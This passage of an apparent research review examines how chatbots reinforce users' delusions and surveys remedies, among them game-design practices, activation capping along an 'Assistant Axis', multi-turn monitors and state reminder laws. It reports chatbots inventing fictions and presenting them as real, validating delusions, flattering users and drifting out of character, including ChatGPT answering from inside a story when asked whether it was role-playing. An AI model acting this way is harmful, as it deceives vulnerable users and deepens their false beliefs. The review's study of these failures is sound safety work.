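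A better reply might be: "I can see why another multiple of 7 made you look twice, but it doesn't show that anyone is sending you a message. The earlier numbers went up by 14, and this one broke that pattern. You noticed the numbers, but I made up the name 'Sevenfold Key' and the other people who had found it. They were part of a character I've stopped playing, and I shouldn't have told you about them as if they were real. If you want to test the rest of the idea, you could count how many of your next 20 receipts end in a multiple of 7. About three will by chance, so if you get about that many, you can put this down to coincidence."

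The figure of three is 15% of 20 receipts, because 15 of the hundred possible endings from 00 to 99 are multiples of 7. The chance that four particular receipts would all end in one is about 1 in 2,000, but that figure makes the match look more surprising than it is. The user could have noticed primes, birthdays or many other patterns, and could have found them in bus tickets or prices instead. Choosing the pattern before looking at the next 20 receipts prevents the user from picking one that happens to fit them.

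The user can count the receipts without the chatbot's help, whereas Allan Brooks had to rely on ChatGPT to judge his encryption test. Even if all 20 receipts showed multiples of 7, that would show only that something was odd about them, not that anyone meant them as a message.

The test could also do harm by giving someone who already spends every night on the numbers 20 more to study. If the user has stopped sleeping or is planning to confront the supposed sender, the reply should probably leave out the test and encourage them to contact someone they trust or a doctor. Nobody has tested the better reply as a whole, and its parts might work less well together than separately.

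### Contradiction and reactance

Many therapists would object that contradicting a delusion can strengthen it. In *Resist the negation reflex*, Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016) describe a therapist's automatic urge to deny a patient's delusion, partly to defend the therapist's own belief in a stable reality. They argue that acting on this urge produces reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be telling them what to think.

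Avoiding the subject isn't a good alternative. Lakeman (2003) complains in *Responding to disturbing beliefs* that the adage "Don't argue but don't reinforce" leaves clinicians with few solutions. Changing the subject or ignoring the belief may not strengthen the delusion, but it can leave the person feeling unheard and more alienated. The clinical guidance that Aquilina and colleagues cite recommends acknowledging the person's distress and asking how the belief affects their life, without agreeing that it is true.

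Contradiction does work on some people. When the chatbot in Costello and colleagues' first experiment argued against a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 12.1 points on average, and 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more. But the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about. They also rated this chatbot as less collaborative than the one that argued for the theory. Arnold and Vakhrusheva write about people with delusions, who may not have such doubts.

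The better reply tries to limit reactance by disputing what the receipts show but not what the user experienced. It also withdraws the claims the chatbot made up, since a user may find "I was wrong" easier to hear than "you are wrong". Both are reasonable guesses, but I think they are more likely to work for a user who still has some doubt.

Trying to be gentle can also reinforce a false belief. A rater in Kirgis and colleagues' study noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate the conspiracy. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, when open-weight models validated a delusional user's emotions, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. "I can see why that made you look twice" is safe only if the next sentence doesn't treat the message as real.

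Removing all warmth would be an overreaction. *FIGS* (2026) examines ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy that gives worse scores for validating users and accepting their framing. The most direct way to score well is to give cold orders and challenge the user's premise. In one example, a person who asked how to be less short-tempered was told to pause for ten seconds, unclench their jaw and lower their voice. ELEPHANT doesn't measure the downsides of such coldness. Coldness may also be unnecessary, since GPT-5.5 was about as safe as the more dismissive Claude Haiku 4.5 in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations.

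### When designers adopt the players' theory

Game designers often adopt players' ideas instead of correcting them, and the game improves. Daily Kos' *Apophenia* (2020) quotes an earlier essay by Berkowitz, in which designers scramble to get players back "or (better yet) incorporate their ideas". In *Dangerous Games*, the ARG designer Bortnick reports that players sometimes come up with material the designers prefer to their own plan, and that the designers can add it to the game without the players knowing.

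Laws recommends this too, but usually as a detour. The game master invents evidence that seems to support the players' theory and leads them into scenes where they eventually find the counterevidence and go back to looking for the real solution. Laws also allows a game master to make the players' theory true after the fact, but recommends this only to talented improvisers. Neither method suits a theory about real receipts, and inventing evidence would be a dangerous way to correct someone who thinks the evidence is real.

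Bortnick also sees the danger outside games. A political "game master" could promote useful ideas that followers had produced themselves, and the followers would accept them more easily because they came from within the group. Even an author who never meant to persuade anyone can lose control of a story. Bortnick recounts that Joseph Matheny, who created Ong's Hat, an early forerunner of ARGs, once found conspiracy theorists camped on his front lawn, convinced that its story was real.

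A chatbot can still build on part of what the user says. Someone fascinated by multiples of 7 may enjoy learning how to test a number for divisibility, or why people find patterns in random digits. The chatbot can also write a thriller about the Sevenfold Key, provided the user has asked for one.

### Fiction and unusual ideas that may be right

Too many corrections would ruin that thriller. Escape-room players object to labels for the same reason. Review the Room says nothing breaks immersion faster than "this is not part of the game" stickers, and would prefer venues to hide or box off whatever players shouldn't touch. NoWayOut, an escape-room operator in Linz, tells players what they can touch before it closes the doors.

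In role-playing games, By Night Studios' *OK Check-In* lets one player ask whether another is all right without stopping the story. If the other player can't answer, there may be a real emergency. A chatbot could agree with the user at the start that a story is fiction, then step outside it briefly if the user seems to be taking it literally or plans to act on it. This check isn't enough by itself, because a user who believes the story may answer that everything is fine.

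If the user sincerely asks whether the story is real, the chatbot should always drop the role. At worst, a novelist gets one unnecessary sentence of clarification, which does very little harm. Brooks did something very like calling "time out" when he asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, but it answered from inside the story.

The same caution could lead a chatbot to dismiss an odd but correct idea. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at changing its answer for good reasons.

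Deciding when to be cautious is hard for models. Aquilina and colleagues had four open-weight models judge whether the user held delusional beliefs and write themselves a recommendation before replying. This made the models confirm delusions less, while a fixed safety instruction had no statistically significant effect. But their judgments were often wrong. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 62% of messages from distressed users who had no delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. Bigger models may judge better, but a chatbot that treats every flagged idea as a sign of illness will insult many people who are merely upset or unconventional.

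Most of the changes in the better reply don't depend on such a judgment. The reply doesn't call the user deluded, and it leaves open whether the receipts have a pattern. A shop's till might number its receipts in sevens. If so, the next 20 receipts would show it, and the user would have been right about the numbers, though not about the message.

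## Changes to the course of a whole conversation

Even a good reply about the receipts might settle the user for only one evening. The next night, the user could open the same conversation and ask the oracle for another number. In ARGs, corrections from the designers help limit players' theories, but so do the game's ending and players' chances to compare notes while it runs.

### How games limit a long fiction

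*The Beast* lasted about three months, and players of *I Love Bees* answered payphones for twelve weeks. Berkowitz describes designers coming out at the end to take a bow and answer questions. An ending like this stops new cues and lets players learn which parts the designers invented, but it doesn't convince everyone. After *Sanningen om Marika*, one participant still believed in the story's hidden people.

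Games also leave gaps between sessions. In I Love Bees, for example, the payphones rang only at the times listed on the game's website. But players may keep working on their theories during a gap, as they did in the two weeks before the first calls.

Members of the Cloudmakers could all examine the same websites. They had to mark every unfounded theory "SPEC", so they saw the marker again with each new theory. The only marker in *Sanningen om Marika* was its pop-up. Live role-players can stop a scene by calling "cut", and they hold debriefings afterwards.

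Each of these practices has a possible counterpart for chatbots. The counterparts differ in what they do to the earlier text of a conversation, which matters because a chatbot's replies depend on that text.

| Practice in games | Counterpart for chatbots | What happens to the earlier text | Evidence about false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between sessions | Break prompts and time limits | It stays | Untested |
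| A planned ending | Ending the conversation and starting a fresh one | It goes, unless memory or the user brings it back | Tests on chatbots only, with mixed results |
| A new game with a new story | Limits on memory | Material from other conversations goes | Untested |
| Puppet masters following the message boards | A monitor that scores many turns | It stays | Early tests on open-weight models |
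| Other players checking a theory | A second model or a person | The checker need not see it | Single cases |
| A marker on every theory | Repeated reminders | It stays | Untested and disputed |
| A debriefing | A list of what the chatbot made up | It stays, with a correction | Tested on volunteers after short conversations |

### Breaks and the half-life of influence

In a statistical model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to the logs of harmed users, a chatbot message's influence on the chatbot's own later messages halves every 2.52 turns. If a chatbot endorses a user's theory once and then writes ten replies that don't endorse it, perhaps because the user needs help with a spreadsheet, the endorsement would keep about 6% of its original influence (0.5^(10/2.52)).

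A spiral rarely contains just one such message, though. After a long run of delusional replies, the next one has about an 80% chance of endorsing the delusion. Ten clean replies would bring this down to about 9%, close to the usual 7%, if the user also left the theory alone. But any reply along the way may endorse the delusion again and renew the influence. With the model's average values, the chance of ten clean replies in a row happening on their own after such a run is about 1 in 80. The model doesn't include the topic of conversation, so changing the subject to a spreadsheet would presumably improve those odds.

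In the logs, influence also lasted longer than the half-life of one message suggests. When the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was high, it tended to still be high 17 chatbot messages later.

The half-life is measured in replies rather than hours, so a user who goes for a walk and returns to the same conversation has used up none of the ten turns. The chatbot will process the same text as before. The walk may still help the user, especially if it leads to a night's sleep or a talk with a friend, but the model doesn't include either.

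The 6% also does not prove that a deliberate pause works. Mehta and colleagues assumed that influence fades at a constant rate, and estimated that rate from conversations in which nobody imposed pauses as an experiment. A user who dropped the subject for ten turns may have already begun to doubt the theory. The researchers also modeled only endorsements and left the effects of refusals and corrections to future work.

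Researchers could test the chatbot's side of this by taking a delusional transcript, adding either ten turns about gardening, ten turns of correction, or nothing, and then sending the same final message. They could test the user's side by teaching volunteers a harmless false theory and giving half of them regular breaks.

Some models already recommend breaks, as the Claude 4.5 models did in Sterna and colleagues' test, though a real person might not have taken the advice.

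### A fresh conversation and limits on memory

Starting a new conversation removes the old text immediately. Mehta and colleagues' model resets all influence to zero at that point, an assumption they did not test.

Evidence from chatbots suggests that the benefit of starting a new conversation depends on the model. In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o became riskier as the conversation grew longer, so starting over would probably have made it safer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective, so starting over might have removed the evidence that something was wrong.

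The user also remembers the theory and can type it in again, which isn't always bad. When Brooks consulted Gemini, he had to present his whole theory at once, and Gemini rejected it. But a user can also paste in the chatbot's old messages, as one of the harmed users did to preserve its personality.

No experiment described here separates the effect of memory from that of other features. California's SB 1119 will nevertheless require companies to switch off "persistent conversational memory" for minors by default from July 1, 2027 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The term means using earlier conversations in later ones.

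The law has exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. They can return to a saved conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. A 16-year-old could therefore continue the same long conversation every day with memory technically off. Companies may also leave memory on for this age group if they have effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from extending earlier conversations on risky topics.

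Such selective forgetting seems better than a complete reset, because a chatbot could forget the "Sevenfold Key" and still remember the user's dog. Ideally, it would also remember that the user had stopped sleeping. The law allows something like this, since it doesn't count information necessary for a child's safety as persistent memory.

### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

Developers train language models to act as a helpful assistant by default, but the models can play many other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors from Anthropic, uses the term "persona drift" for a model's slide from its usual character into harmful or bizarre behavior.

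The researchers looked for this drift in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Three open-weight models answered the same 240 questions as the default assistant and while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. The researchers averaged the activations for the default assistant and subtracted the average for the characters the models had fully adopted, which gave a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis, called its projection, measures how much the model is behaving like the default assistant.

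Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, both of which are common in accounts of delusional spirals. The most drift tended to follow messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature.

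Drift is a warning sign, but it is not always harmful. The further a model was from its assistant character in one reply, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the projection, a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activation, v is the Assistant Axis (with a length of 1) and τ is the floor, the rule is:

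new h = h − v × min(projection of h on v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 5, a projection of 7 doesn't change. A projection of 2 is 3 below the floor, so the rule adds 3 units along the Assistant Axis without changing the rest of the activation. The researchers applied the rule at every token, in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tried to make the model adopt a harmful character. It reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. The researchers had used these same tests to choose the best settings, so results on new tests might be slightly worse. None of the four measured fiction writing, which capping seems most likely to damage.

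In one of their case studies on delusion, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen hedged at first but later replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged throughout and encouraged healthier behavior.

This is promising, but it is one example with a simulated user, whose messages could not change in response to the better replies. The three models were also well behind the leading ones of the time. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in products as an open challenge. A follow-up study, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), reports that floors set on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in another language lies below the English floor, capping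 would alter ordinary replies.

Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message largely predicted where the next reply fell on the axis, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. This suggests that a chatbot may recover quickly. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal stock tips but returned to its normal range after a series of practical how-to questions. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. Bing's chatbot similarly returned to plain answers when Roose asked about a rake.

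This seems to conflict with Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier replies matter most. But the analysis didn't include those replies as a separate influence, and messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so the latest message may partly reflect the earlier ones. The two studies also measure different things, since a model can endorse a delusion in its ordinary assistant voice. A practical task may well bring a chatbot back to normal, but a user who returns to the old subject could quickly undo this.

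### Monitoring a whole conversation

Jared Moore told Stanford HAI that chatbots lack ways to "tap the brakes" on a spiraling conversation. He and his colleagues suggest that developers could add filters to detect these spirals. Lu and colleagues propose using the Assistant Axis to measure drift in real time, and Mehta and colleagues recommend watching for gradual escalation instead of single bad messages.

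Scoring many turns together should reduce false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 3% of ordinary replies. If one flag raises an alarm, a harmless conversation with 100 replies has about a 95% chance of a false alarm. If the alarm requires five flags in 20 replies, the chance in any given block of 20 is about 1 in 4,000. In the logs of harmed users, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of messages, or nearly six in every 20, so the stricter alarm would often still go off.

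That calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. If it misreads one page of a fantasy novel or one message about someone's religion, it will probably misread the next few too. Mehta and colleagues warn that figurative and religious statements are especially easy to misclassify. They consider their method unsuitable for diagnosis, screening or automated enforcement. They want any safety system built on such work to include human review and a way to contest decisions.

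Their model needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, so analysts could study patterns across conversations without reading the text. But a program has to process every message to produce the labels, and anyone reviewing an alarm would see at least part of the conversation. Mehta and colleagues also mention that a company could misuse the same tools to identify vulnerable users and keep them chatting.

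A monitor is only useful if its alarms lead to a sensible response. A developer could start with a mild one, such as having the chatbot drop a persona or having a second model review the conversation, and reserve more intrusive steps for signs of danger. If the monitor mistook a novelist's fiction for a false belief, the novelist would hardly notice the mild response.

### A second model or another person

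A second chatbot can serve as an outside check, as Gemini did for Brooks. But Gemini went along with the theory when reporters gave it excerpts from the middle of the conversation, so users should probably give the second chatbot the claim without the transcript. For Brooks, it would have been enough to ask neutrally whether a certain method could break 1024-bit encryption.

A second model can't easily check claims about the user's private life or the chatbot's consciousness, and it may have learned the same habits as the chatbot in training. A person who knows the user can notice that they have stopped eating, even if the user never mentions it to the chatbot.

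Dohnány and colleagues expect the feedback loop to increase social isolation as well as false belief, so as the conversation goes on, the user may have few people left to provide an outside check when one is most needed. A chatbot could suggest asking friends early, while the user still sees them, and help the user describe the theory without the flattering names. It should also encourage the user to show them the original evidence, because a friend who sees only a screenshot may be impressed, as Brooks's friend Louis was.

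### Laws that require reminders

Since November 5, 2025, New York has required companies to remind users that a companion chatbot is not a person, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Companies must do this at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. The rule covers adults as well as minors. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

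California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that companies must give adults a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

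SB 1119 will replace those rules for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. From July 1, 2027, chatbots that minors can use must remind them periodically that they are dealing with an AI, though the law sets no interval. By default, use will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. It is unclear whether the old three-hour reminder will lapse on January 1, when California laws usually take effect, leaving a gap of six months before the new rules begin.

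The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots, so a teenager can switch to another company's chatbot after two hours. Adults may also face the limits, because a company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the protections to everyone.

A reminder every three hours that a chatbot isn't human would do little to correct most of the false beliefs described so far. Under New York's rule, someone who chatted for fourteen hours without a long break, as Brooks did on an average day, would receive five notices a day, but Brooks already knew that ChatGPT was a program. A user who thinks a chatbot is a new kind of conscious being also agrees that it isn't human, so the notice would not contradict them. SB 1119 addresses the problem more directly by requiring reasonable measures to stop chatbots from telling minors that they are conscious, simulating romantic interest or praising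 them excessively.

Reminders may also do harm. In a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, described by Michigan State University (2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius argue that the effect probably depends on the subject of the conversation. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they suggest that a reminder could make a lonely person seeking support more distressed, while someone having a less emotional conversation might hardly mind it. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality.

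That death shows that someone can know a chatbot isn't human and still be dangerously attached to it, but it doesn't show that a reminder contributed. The commentary offers no experimental evidence and calls for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute raises a related doubt, that even warnings better than "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may not overcome people's deep tendency to treat chatbots as human.

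A useful experiment would compare different messages as well as different intervals. One group could read "You are talking to an AI", and another could read "The AI made up the Sevenfold Key". Like the Cloudmakers' "SPEC" label, the second message marks a particular idea as doubtful. It would be harder to automate because the chatbot would have to keep track of what it had invented.

### Ending a valued conversation

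Ending or resetting a conversation may take away something the user values. To someone like James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot, a reset could feel like a death. No study described here has measured this distress or tested whether the user's belief fades once the conversation is gone.

An abrupt ending could also become part of the story. A user with a theory like Brooks's could decide that the authorities had shut the conversation down. A time limit that ends a session just after the chatbot has promised to reveal the next secret might keep the user speculating, as the countdown in I Love Bees kept players speculating.

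The way games end suggests some precautions. The chatbot could announce the ending in advance, resolve or withdraw its open mysteries, and list the claims it invented. It should continue in its ordinary voice if the user asks whether the ending is a test. Letting the user save a copy of the conversation would probably soften the loss and could help a doctor or friend understand what happened, although the user could also paste it into another chatbot.
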